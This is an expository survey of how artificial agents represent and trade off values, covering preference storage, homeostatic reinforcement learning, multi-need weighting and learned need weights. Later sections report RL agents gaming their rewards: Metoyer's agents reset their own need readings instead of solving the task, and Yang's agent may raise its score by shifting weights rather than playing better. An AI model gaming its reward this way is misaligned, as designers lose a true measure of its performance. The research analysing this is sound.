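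### What an agent can store

The designer of an artificial agent must decide how the agent will store its evaluations. One option is a ranking of outcomes. If the ranking includes gambles, the agent could in principle calculate its utilities from the ranking. Pollock argues that no agent could do this in a complex environment, because the ranking would not fit in its memory.

Suppose 30 features of the world matter to the agent, each with two possible values, such as a parcel being intact or broken. That makes 60 simple facts, and a description of a situation can include or omit each one, so there are 2⁶⁰ descriptions to rank, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Pollock gives 8 × 10¹⁹, about seventy times too high. With 150 features there are 2³⁰⁰ descriptions, more than his estimate of the number of particles in the universe.

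These counts include descriptions that contradict themselves, such as one in which the parcel is both intact and broken. Without those, each description gives a feature one of two values or omits it, so 30 features give 3³⁰ descriptions, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. This is still far more than the 10⁹ bits that Pollock cites as an estimate of human memory, but a large data centre could store it. For machines, the argument therefore depends on the case with 150 features, where the corrected count is about 4 × 10⁷¹, more than any machine could store.

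Numbers take up much less space than a ranking if the values of separate facts usually add up. The agent then needs only one number for each possible state of each feature, or about 300 numbers for 150 features, and can compute everything else when required, which a ranking doesn't allow. Suppose the robot at 15 per cent charge ranks a full battery above an £8 fee, and the fee above mapping a new street. This ranking doesn't settle whether the battery is better than the fee and the map together. In the earlier table, the battery is worth 30 and the other two add up to 13, so the robot should charge. If the battery were worth only 10, the ranking would be the same, but the robot should take the fee and the map.

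The value of a combination isn't always the sum of the values of its parts. In Pollock's example, a friend offers the agent a dish of vanilla ice cream on condition that it eats a dill pickle first. The pickle makes the ice cream less valuable. Pollock's solution is to store a separate entry for the combination, which replaces the sum. If ice cream alone is worth 10, a pickle followed by ice cream is worth 3, and ice cream with fudge is worth 14, then the agent values a pickle followed by ice cream with fudge at 3 + 14 − 10 = 7. It subtracts the 10 because it would otherwise count the ice cream twice. An entry can also be a formula, so that charging becomes more valuable as the battery runs down.

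The method saves space only if such exceptions are fairly rare. If every pair among the 300 facts needed its own entry, the agent could easily store the nearly 45,000 extra numbers. But if larger groups also needed their own entries, the store would grow towards the size of the ranking.

Pollock's argument is about rankings that an agent stores more or less as lists. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe a more compact way to store them, the conditional preference network, or CP-net, which records preferences that hold when everything else stays the same. For each feature, the user says which other features affect the preference, then ranks the feature's values for each combination of those other features' values. In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine to red with fish soup, and red wine to white with vegetable soup. These three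 statements rank all four possible dinners, from best to worst, as fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white.

If each feature depends on at most two others, each needs at most four rows in the network. The table compares the storage each method needs.

| Method | 30 features | 150 features |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, Pollock's count | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
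| Full ranking without contradictions | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁷¹ |
| Numbers that add up | 60 | 300 |
| CP-net, at most two influences per feature | 120 | 600 |

So an agent can store some very large rankings, but a CP-net does not give Pollock's agent everything it needs. It may record that the robot prefers a full battery to an empty one, and being paid to being unpaid, without determining whether the robot would rather be paid with an empty battery or unpaid with a full one. Boutilier and colleagues also leave out risk, whereas Pollock's agent has to compare plans with uncertain results.

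Comparing two outcomes can also be slow. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), finding the best outcome in a CP-net without loops takes time proportional to the network's size. But deciding whether one outcome beats another is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. CP-nets suit a shopping site whose customers won't put numbers on their tastes, while a robot that must weigh a fee against a chance of being stranded is better off with numbers.

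### "Subjective value" in the brain

Neuroeconomists, who combine economic models with measurements of brain activity, use "subjective value" for something narrower than a subjective value function. *From desire to subjective value* (Hartner, 2014) gives their working definition as the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons that predicts, with some randomness, what an agent will choose. When choices fit expected utility theory, this firing rate must be proportional to expected utility. When choices don't fit the theory, the firing rate must still match them.

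To find out whether any neurons fit this definition, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different juices in varying amounts and worked out the value of each juice from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey is indifferent between one unit of juice A and four units of juice B, for example, a unit of A is worth four units of B to it. The researchers recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some cells fired in line with the value of a juice on offer, some in line with the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others responded to particular juices. In a study of 557 cells, the response to a juice stayed largely the same whichever other juice was offered with it, which suggests that the cells encode more than a comparison between the two juices.

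These signals depend on the animal's condition, as the robot's value for charge does. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons that respond less to an odour once the animal has drunk its fill of the matching juice. But the signals need not measure conscious pleasure. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains that "subjective value" in economics refers to what an individual chooses, and that researchers can measure it by how much people will pay for a food. *Economic and social values in the brain* distinguishes value signals that occur when people receive a reward from those that occur when they anticipate or choose one.

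It is less clear which signals cause choices. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias an animal's choices, but *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports conflicting results from experiments that damaged or switched off the region. Several other regions also carry subjective value signals.

Hartner thinks desire would be useless as an explanation if it were the subjective value that neuroscientists have found. Every option on offer has some subjective value, including those the agent rejects, so it would be true but trivial that people need a desire in order to act. He also doesn't think desire can be utility, because choices sometimes depart from expected utility. In the Allais paradox, for example, people's choices between lotteries change with outcomes that should make no difference, which violates the independence axiom. He argues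 that neuroeconomists took their concepts from economics and don't need the everyday idea of desire to explain choice, though he doesn't deny that desires exist.

His argument against identifying desire with subjective value is better than his argument about utility, although a defender of desire could say that the comparative strength of desires provides the explanation. The argument about utility assumes that desires would have to predict choice perfectly, but we don't ordinarily expect them to. Jack, for example, wants to quit smoking but continues to smoke. Dietrich and List would also dispute that explanations in terms of neurons make everyday psychology unnecessary. We explain why a cat comes into the kitchen by saying that it wants food and believes there is some there. If it smells food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead. An account of the cat's neurons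 would be far harder to adjust. They think brain recordings can help decide between theories about preferences without replacing those theories.

### The reasons behind a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection to all of these interpretations. The paper calls preference a "thin" concept because it specifies only that one option ranks above another. The ranking may describe a disposition to choose, a liking or an overall judgement, but it never includes the agent's reasons. Values such as health, humour and honesty are "thick" because they also describe the thing being valued. The paper argues that without the reasons, we are unlikely to predict someone's preferences among new options correctly.

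The robot's −15 has this problem. Suppose the engineers got it by adding −10 for the towing bill, −3 for blocking the pavement and −2 for the customer's wait. If towing becomes free, the total should be −5. Job A is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, so the robot should prefer it to the safe job worth 6, but a robot that has stored only the total will keep refusing job A.

A decision theorist can fix this case by storing the three parts separately, as Pollock's method would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in treating a utility function as a sum of distinct judgements, but don't think it is enough. Some judgements are hard to reduce to observable features. For example, to decide whether a research paper is novel, you have to compare it with what the field already knows. Even when people trade one value against another, the total doesn't explain why they made that trade. Zhi-Xuan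 and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by separate standards, combine the results where they can, and then decide.

A delivery robot may not need to know why people prefer what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward function can be suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. The reasons behind preferences matter more when circumstances change unexpectedly. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that landowners owned all the space above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. A record showing only that people preferred unlimited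 ownership would not have indicated that they might accept this limit.

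## How can bodily needs be turned into a value function?

In the delivery robot's table of values, filling the battery was worth 1 at 90 per cent charge and 30 at 15 per cent. A designer using such a table would have to choose a number for every level of charge and of every other need. Homeostatic reinforcement learning replaces the table with a formula that rewards an agent for outcomes that support homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, water, blood sugar and other such variables within narrow bounds.

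The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives, which arise from unmet needs. His theory dominated the study of motivation into the 1950s, but it had trouble explaining why animals eat before they run short of energy. It also could not explain why people want money, which satisfies no bodily need by itself. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combined Hull's idea with reinforcement learning, which passes value back from a reward to whatever predicts it. On this account, money can become valuable to an agent because it has led to meals.

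### From a need to a reward

The agent's internal state is a list of levels, such as its energy and its water. The set point is the list of levels at which its needs are met. The drive measures how far the internal state is from the set point:

D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first need and h₁* is its set point. The formula raises each deviation to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings:

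r = D(before) − D(after)

An outcome that moves the agent away from its set point has a negative reward. The designer chooses the drive's parameters, m and n. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin's text gives m = n = 1 for this case, but those values make the drive the sum of the deviations. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the correct values.

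With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the energy deficit if energy is the only unmet need. Food that cuts the deficit from 4 to 3 is worth 16 − 9 = 7, while the same food is worth only 4 − 1 = 3 if it cuts the deficit from 2 to 1. If the agent also has a water deficit of 3, cutting the energy deficit from 4 to 3 reduces the drive from √(256 + 81) to √(81 + 81), or from about 18.36 to 12.73. Thirst therefore makes the food less rewarding, lowering its worth from 7 to about 5.63.

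Other exponents give different results for the same three meals.

| Exponents | Energy deficit 4 to 3 | Energy deficit 2 to 1 | 4 to 3, with a water deficit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, m = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n = 2, m = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| n = 2, m = 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 7 | 3 | 5.6 |

Only the last row makes food both worth more to a hungry agent and worth less to a thirsty one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. They cite evidence of both effects in animals: rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

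The formula can also produce the robot's table. If charge is the robot's only need and the set point is a full battery, the value of filling the battery is the deficit raised to the power n/m. When n/m is about 1.59, a fill from 15 per cent is worth thirty times as much as a fill from 90 per cent.

The price of the meal, by contrast, does not depend on how hungry the buyer is. Suppose each meal costs £4 and the agent values each pound at one unit. If it starts with an energy deficit of 4 and no thirst, it should buy a first meal, worth 7, and a second, worth 5, but not a third, worth 3. An economist would say almost the same thing, that the agent should buy until another meal is no longer worth its price. The drive also explains why the third meal is worth less than the first.

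This reward also makes the agent cautious. From a deficit of 4, two units of food are worth 12 and four units are worth 16. A coin toss between four units and nothing is worth 8 on average, so the agent prefers two units for certain. Bernoulli's utility curve for wealth has the same effect, but it always rises. The food reward falls when the agent eats past its set point, so five units are worth only 15.

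### Why reward and stability are the same aim

If D₀ is the agent's drive at the start, D₁ its drive one step later, and so on, the discounted sum of its rewards is

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once with weight −1 and once with weight γ, which together make −(1 − γ). D₂ appears with weights −γ and γ², which make −γ(1 − γ). Collecting the terms gives

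R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so as long as γ is below 1, it can increase R only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. The policy that collects the most reward is therefore also the one that keeps the agent closest to its set point, with early deviations counting more than late ones. This equivalence is Keramati and Gutkin's main result.

If γ is 1, the second term is zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one route to the set point over another. Suppose three agents start with an energy deficit of 4, with n = 4 and m = 2 as before. One eats quickly, one eats slowly and one nearly starves before eating a large meal.

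| Deficit at each step | Drive at each step | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 16, 4, 0, 0 | 15.6 | 16 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 16, 9, 4, 0 | 14.74 | 16 |
| 4, 9, 0, 0 | 16, 81, 0, 0 | 7.9 | 16 |

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable, which might explain why they do. The argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. A designer could instead penalize the agent at every step by its full current drive, and the agent would then avoid near-starvation even without discounting (γ = 1).

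The proof covers only paths that end at the set point. For a run that stops after T steps at any drive, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a formula that subtracts a further γ^(T−1)·D_T, so an agent that starves is penalized for its final deficit. But an agent destroyed by accident at its set point loses no reward. Its drive there is zero, so the most it could have expected from the rest of its life is also zero, and any later hunger would have made the total negative. A designer who wants the robot to stay off dangerous bridges has to add a separate penalty for being destroyed.

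The reward in *ForageWorld*, a simulated world with predators, avoids this problem. According to *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), agents receive positive reward only while their health, food, drink and energy are all above a threshold, so they are rewarded for each further step they stay healthy. However, a starving agent gets no positive reward for a meal that leaves it below the threshold.

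### Acting before the need arises

A simple thermostat responds to a deviation only after it has happened, but animals can learn to act beforehand. In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin set out to explain, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in anticipation of the ethanol.

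Hull's theory has difficulty explaining why an animal warms up at a cue that predicts ethanol, because warming takes it away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could respond to the cue by raising their temperature or by doing nothing. The simulated ethanol arrived an hour later either way. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of changes in drive over the next 24 hours. The agents learned to warm themselves because a small early deviation spared them a larger one later, and their temperature overshot the set point when the ethanol did not come.

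The simulation shows that the reward can produce the behaviour, though it had only two possible actions and its designers supplied the useful one. The result is weaker evidence that animals compute such a reward. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal should also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold, whereas a rival theory treats anticipation as purely reflexive. If animals failed to learn this, it could count against Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

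Accepting a short-term deviation also matters when needs interact. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin give the example of fever, in which the body moves away from its normal temperature to fight an infection. In the simulated foraging task of *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), water relieves thirst, but the agent loses two levels of oxygen for every step it spends submerged, and it dies if it runs out of water or oxygen. An agent that evaluated actions only by the next change in drive could easily choose badly in such cases.

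Learning from bad experiences is also dangerous if some of them are lethal. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with agents that knew nothing at first and could move their internal state up or down by one unit at a time. One agent started 30 units from its set point and never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents with 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. The agents turned back because each step away from the set point brought a small punishment. All of them would have survived if the lethal limit were 100 units, but at least one would have died if it were 50. A real robot may not move in such small steps, and a single bad decision may leave it stranded.

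### Simulated animals and their diets

More recent work gives the same reward to agents that must control a body. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints and two nutrients, red and blue. The level of each nutrient fell slowly, and eating a ball of food raised the matching level by 0.1. The animal died if either level moved more than 1 from its set point. An animal that started at the set point and never ate would last about 6,700 steps.

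The drive was the sum of the two squared deviations, and the reward was 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. The animal got no direct reward for walking or approaching food, but it learned to do both because it could not otherwise keep its nutrients up.

The researchers then gave the trained animals food in which every ball had the same unbalanced mixture. Biologists use such diets to find out how a real animal compromises when it can't get the right amount of everything. Suppose it needs 6 units of each nutrient, and the food contains two units of red for every unit of blue. The three patterns that biologists have described would give these results:

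| Pattern | Red eaten | Blue eaten | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 7.2 | 3.6 | Stop at the point nearest the target |
| Equal distance | 8 | 4 | Let the excess of one equal the shortage of the other |
| No interaction | 12 | 6 | Meet the target for blue and ignore red |

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns, with 20 test sessions for each mixture. Which pattern appeared depended on the metabolism the researchers gave the animal. When the nutrients were independent, the animal followed the closest-distance pattern. When a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, it followed the equal-distance pattern. The no-interaction pattern appeared when the body discarded any change in one nutrient, so the animal had no reason to respond to that change.

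In a further experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the metabolism fixed and varied each nutrient's weight in the drive, from equal weights to 16 to 1 in favour of blue. As the ratio rose, the animals tolerated larger errors in red and moved from the closest-distance pattern towards no interaction. A designer can therefore change an agent's long-run diet by changing one ratio. The drawback was that on some diets too few animals survived the 8,000-step test for an average to be reported. The reported averages include only survivors, so they show how successful animals ate, not how often the method kept animals alive.

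### When another agent's hunger counts

The agents described so far each look after one body. In experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built a simple version of this situation for artificial agents. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it on. The other, the Partner, depends on what the Possessor passes to it. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The run ends when either agent's energy has been low for ten steps in a row.

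Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions. It had only its own drive, or it could also observe the Partner's energy, or its drive included the Partner's, or it had both the observation and the shared drive. In the last two conditions the Possessor's drive was

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

An agent's drive in this task is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when its energy is low. When both agents have low energy, eating the food reduces the Possessor's total drive by about 2.9, and passing it reduces that total by about 1.5. The Possessor therefore has reason to feed itself first and then its Partner. A weight of 1 on the Partner's drive would count the two agents' needs equally, much as a utilitarian counts people's wellbeing.

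Over 20 training runs in each condition, Possessors learned to share only when their own drive included the Partner's. Seeing that the Partner was low on energy made no difference by itself. Possessors with the shared drive but no view of the Partner passed food very often, as a precaution. Those that could also see the Partner's energy passed food more selectively, when the Partner needed it.

The result held when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor of five positions. In one version, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an outward "expression", five numbers that depended on the Partner's internal state. It learned to decode these by comparing its own expressions with its own energy, which works only because both agents express themselves in the same way. The table shows how long both agents stayed alive on average.

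| Possessor's condition | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Infers the Partner's state, own drive only | 342 to 356 |
| Shared drive | 2,147 |
| Infers the Partner's state and shares its drive | 2,625 to 2,812 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and gets no food starves after about 333 steps, so the Possessors in the top row gave almost no help. Agents also shared food in a two-dimensional field where either could become too weak to move. One agent fetched food and revived the other.

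Yoshida and Man wrote concern for others into the drive, so these experiments don't show that it emerges from self-regulation. They do show that information about another agent's need is not enough to make a self-regulating agent help. This may be because, under the formula for total reward, a well-fed Possessor loses nothing when the run ends, so even the Partner's death gives it no selfish reason to share. If a living Partner brought food in return, a Possessor with only its own drive might well learn to look after the Partner.

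### Who chooses the set points?

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets its reward from a designer, but no one scores an animal's actions. The taste of an apple is only a sensation until the animal's brain gives it a value. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. They resolve it by treating reward as progress towards a set point, which the agent can compute for itself.

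This moves the difficulty from choosing the reward to choosing the set point, which is a real gain for bodily needs. Evolution has given animals set points for food and water, and engineers can roughly estimate a robot's set points from the limits of its battery and motors. The exponents and weights are harder to justify. An engineer can't derive an n/m of 1.59 from the properties of a battery, and the nutrition experiments show how much such choices can matter.

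Set points can also move. Keramati and Gutkin hold them fixed, but suggest that letting them adapt to experience could help explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity. An agent that could freely move its own set points could easily satisfy itself by redefining any deficit as the ideal.

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to ambitions such as financial security and professional status. A student who decides to become a lawyer can then judge each step by whether it brings that goal closer, without comparing every possible future. They cite an experiment as evidence that people try to keep several quantities in balance. Participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and responded both to how many animals were on offer and to which kind they were short of. But their pay depended on whichever kind they had fewer of, so balancing the zoo also earned them more money.

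People are not born with set points for goals such as becoming a lawyer. If reward is progress towards a goal, choosing goals for their reward is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs lead to more complex goals, and that friends and advertising supply others, but they admit that they do not know how people set their goals. Theories of curiosity and self-set goals address how an artificial agent might do so.

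### Can it cover desires that never satiate?

Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system, and leave novelty and social rewards for future work. Money is an important test because many people who have plenty still want more. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study in which New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. That looks like a set point for daily income, but it doesn't show that the drivers had one for wealth. An owner of fifty delivery robots who reinvests every pound may have no set point for wealth, and the total amount of money would then describe the owner's aim better than the distance from a target.

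Some pleasures also continue after the need has gone. People eat dessert when they are full, and Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a constant T to its reward:

r = D(before) − D(after) + T

In the simulation, agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents with the tasty food settled above it. When the drive is the squared deviation, adding T is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrient in each portion. If T is 2 and K is 1, the agent behaves as if its ideal level were one unit higher, but it still stops eating eventually.

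In the same expression, the new set point moves further away as K gets smaller, and at K = 0, when nothing satisfies the desire, there is no set point. The delivery robot's desire to map new streets is of this kind, because mapping a street doesn't charge its battery. A designer can still give the robot a constant reward of 5 for each new street, but then the total reward has no upper limit, and the proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable no longer applies. If this reward is large enough, the robot will map streets until its battery is flat.

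### When the agent misjudges what it consumes

An animal usually can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal helped. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the meal's effect on its body from taste, smell and texture, and calculates the reward from that estimate. Its body then changes by the actual amount. This would explain why animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. It would also explain a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach.

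The equivalence between reward and stability holds only if these estimates are right on average. An agent that overestimates the nutrients in what it consumes can collect high estimated reward while its needs go unmet. Its choices may still be subjectively rational, like those of the robot with a faulty gauge. The simulated four-legged animals made a similar mistake on some of the unbalanced diets. Blue balls had contained only blue nutrient in training, so animals short of blue kept collecting them in the tests. Every ball in the tests was mostly red, so these animals took in far too much red.

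In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) deny that a simple weighted sum can represent several needs. They describe an agent that has no direct access to its body and must infer its condition from limited signals. They predict that it would return to a place where it had met signals that used to indicate food, even if the substance there had no nutritional value, until its unmet needs grew large enough to outweigh the misleading signals. They report no experiment, but the prediction follows from the agent's design.

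Noise in the body's signals can be as harmful as a misleading taste. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, tested agents that had to find food and water on a small grid. The agents used active inference, which means they had no separate reward and chose plans they expected to bring their observations close to preferred levels. Agents that attended equally to every internal signal read each one correctly 65 per cent of the time and survived 19.9 per cent of their trials. Other agents concentrated on whichever need they believed to be most urgent, which made that reading 90 per cent accurate and the rest about 57 per cent. They survived 41.4 per cent of trials, over 11 layouts with 32 runs each. Concentrating on the least urgent need was worse than equal attention. Even a planner that knew exactly how the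 environment worked survived about 66 per cent of trials.

An agent may also be able to change the reading itself. Metoyer gave agents three artificial needs (to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors) and the task of finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. In one setting, all 20 training runs solved the task with these needs, compared with 11 of 20 with the task's reward alone. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero, as if the delivery robot could set its battery gauge to full. Across four settings, 2 of 80 runs solved the task with this action available, down from 71 without it.

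The agents did not maximize their reward. They began each run with a drive of 0.75, so resetting alone could earn them at most 0.75 in total. In the layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then going to the goal. The trained agents instead kept their needs low and otherwise behaved almost at random, so the problem was how they learned, not what the reward favored. When Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, all 20 runs solved the task again, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did.

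## How does an agent decide between several needs and desires?

The drive formula settles conflicts between bodily needs by combining their deficits into one number. It is less useful for desires that have no set point, or for options that are each good in a different way. In those cases, designers mostly use a weighted sum, weights that change with the agent's condition, or a fixed order of priority.

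Suppose a worker who cares about pay and free time has two job offers. Job A pays £36,000 a year after tax, with 20 days' leave. Job B pays £34,000, with 35 days. A worker who values only money would take job A.

### Adding up pay and leave

In a weighted sum, the worker might give one point to each £1,000 of salary and 0.1 points to each day of leave, so that a day off is worth £100. Job A then scores 36 + 2 = 38 and job B scores 34 + 3.5 = 37.5. Job B pays £2,000 less but gives 15 more days of leave, so the worker should take it only if a day off is worth more than about £133 to them.

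A function that scores options on several features like this is called a multi-attribute utility function. Adding the scores is justified only if pay and leave are additively independent, meaning that the worker's preferences between gambles depend on the chances of each salary and of each amount of leave, but not on how the two are paired.

One can test this with two coin tosses. The first gives the worker either job A or job B. The second gives either the best of both (£36,000 and 35 days) or the worst of both (£34,000 and 20 days). Each toss offers an even chance of either salary and an even chance of either amount of leave, so the worker must find them equally good:

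½u(36, 20) + ½u(34, 35) = ½u(36, 35) + ½u(34, 20)

If we set the utility of the worst combination, u(34, 20), to zero and double both sides, we get

u(36, 35) = u(36, 20) + u(34, 35)

So the value of the two advantages together is the sum of their separate values. Many people would fail this test. Someone who would spend the extra pay on travelling during the extra leave should prefer the second toss, and someone who dreads getting neither advantage should prefer the first.

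A weaker condition is that preferences between gambles on pay don't depend on the amount of leave, and preferences between gambles on leave don't depend on the amount of pay. The utility then has the form a·u₁ + b·u₂ + c·u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are separate utilities for pay and leave. The constant c is positive for the traveller, negative for the person who fears having neither, and zero when simple addition works.

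### Changing weights and fixed orders

With fixed weights, a worker would make the same choice whether rested or exhausted. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026) proposes an architecture in which the agent's motivation to satisfy a need is the need's long-term priority multiplied by the agent's current dissatisfaction with it. The paper compares the list of priorities to a personality.

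Suppose the worker's priorities have the same weights as before, 1 and 0.1. Dissatisfaction with pay is 0.5 when living costs are £30,000 a year and 0.6 when they are £35,000. Dissatisfaction with rest is 0.4 for a rested worker and 1 for an exhausted one. If living costs are £30,000, a day off is worth £80 to a rested worker and £200 to an exhausted one.

With a fixed order, the worker first asks which jobs cover the living costs and then picks the one with more leave.

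| Method | Rested, costs £30,000 | Exhausted, costs £30,000 | Exhausted, costs £35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | A | A | A |
| Fixed weights | A (38 to 37.5) | A (38 to 37.5) | A (38 to 37.5) |
| Changing weights | A (18.8 to 18.4) | B (20.5 to 20) | B (23.9 to 23.6) |
| Fixed order | B | B | A |

In the last column, with changing weights, the worker chooses a job whose pay falls £1,000 short of the bills, because enough leave makes up for the shortfall. With a fixed order, no amount of leave could make up for it. A fixed order protects the most important needs, but it conflicts with the continuity axiom and can be impractical. If the delivery robot put avoiding a flat battery strictly before everything else, it would never leave its charger, because every trip carries some risk of a flat battery.

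Designers can avoid this by requiring only that the first need be met well enough. *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems* (Yang, 2023) takes this rule from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy runs from physiological needs through safety, love and belonging, and esteem to self-actualisation. An agent must satisfy its needs at one level to a certain degree before it moves on to the next. Simpler robots have long used fixed orders too. *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (Yang, 2023) reports that most behaviour-based robots, which run many simple behaviours in parallel, have built-in priorities that put basics such as avoiding obstacles and charging the battery first.

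Psychologists have long disputed whether people's needs follow Maslow's order. People fast for religious reasons, for example, and some risk their lives for strangers. Needs from several levels can also motivate a person at once, according to Yang's survey, with the lower ones more likely to dominate. An engineer can still use the order in a robot, but needs evidence that it suits the robot. The theory's accuracy about people matters more when the aim is to imitate them, as in *Learning to Simulate Daily Activities via Modeling Dynamic Human Needs* (2023), which uses Maslow's levels to generate realistic sequences of daily activities.

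### When the agent learns its own weights

A designer who doesn't know the right weights could let the agent find them. Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, tried this in scenarios based on the shooting game Doom. The agent had four sources of utility: its health, its ammunition, the number of enemies it killed and a reward from the environment, such as one for staying alive. Its reward at each step was

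R = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + n₃u₃ + n₄u₄

where each u is the utility from one source and each n is the weight of the matching need. Yang calls this sum an expected utility, with the weights in place of probabilities. But a weight measures how much a need matters, not how likely an outcome is, so the formula is really a weighted sum. All the weights started at 0.25, and the agent learned to adjust them along with its actions.

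Yang built two versions, IV-DQN and IV-A2C, and compared them with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, DDQN, A2C and PPO) whose weights stayed at 0.25. The new versions had higher average scores in Yang's curves. IV-DQN did best in an open arena, and IV-A2C did better than it in the other three scenarios.

The learned weights give reason to doubt these scores. In two scenarios where the task was to survive as long as possible, IV-A2C's weight on kills rose to about 1, while its weights on health, ammunition and the environment's reward fell to about zero. A simpler explanation than Yang's comparison of the agent to a brave hero is that an agent can raise a weighted average by moving all the weight to its largest term. Suppose a step brings utilities of 1 for a kill, −0.3 for lost health, −0.2 for ammunition and 0.1 for staying alive. With equal weights the reward is 0.15,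 and with all the weight on kills it is 1, though the agent has done the same thing.

Killing the monsters may also have been the best way to survive. In a corridor where the agent had to reach a vest, the weights settled at about 0.6 for the vest and 0.4 for kills, which seems sensible. But Yang doesn't define the average score. If it is the weighted reward, an agent that chooses its own weights can score higher than agents with fixed weights without playing any better.

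Yang's later experiments with teams of agents are more convincing because they measure battles won and enemies killed. In *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* (2024), needs-driven teams in the strategy game StarCraft II beat rival methods when seven fighters faced a swarm of 32, and in a battle between mixed groups. They had no clear advantage with three soldiers on each side. Yang found that results depended heavily on how the designer defined the utilities, so the designer still has much of the work to do even when agents learn the weights.

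Priorities can also affect whether an agent learns at all. Kolonin and Krykov trained an agent to play ping-pong against a wall, with four needs: to gain reward for hitting the ball, avoid punishment for missing it, meet new situations and predict what happens. When the agent gave equal priority to reward and punishment, it learned more slowly and in some set-ups never learned to play, because punishment discouraged it from trying new moves. When reward had priority, it learned in every set-up. Kolonin and Krykov describe this result without giving scores.

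### Curiosity against self-maintenance

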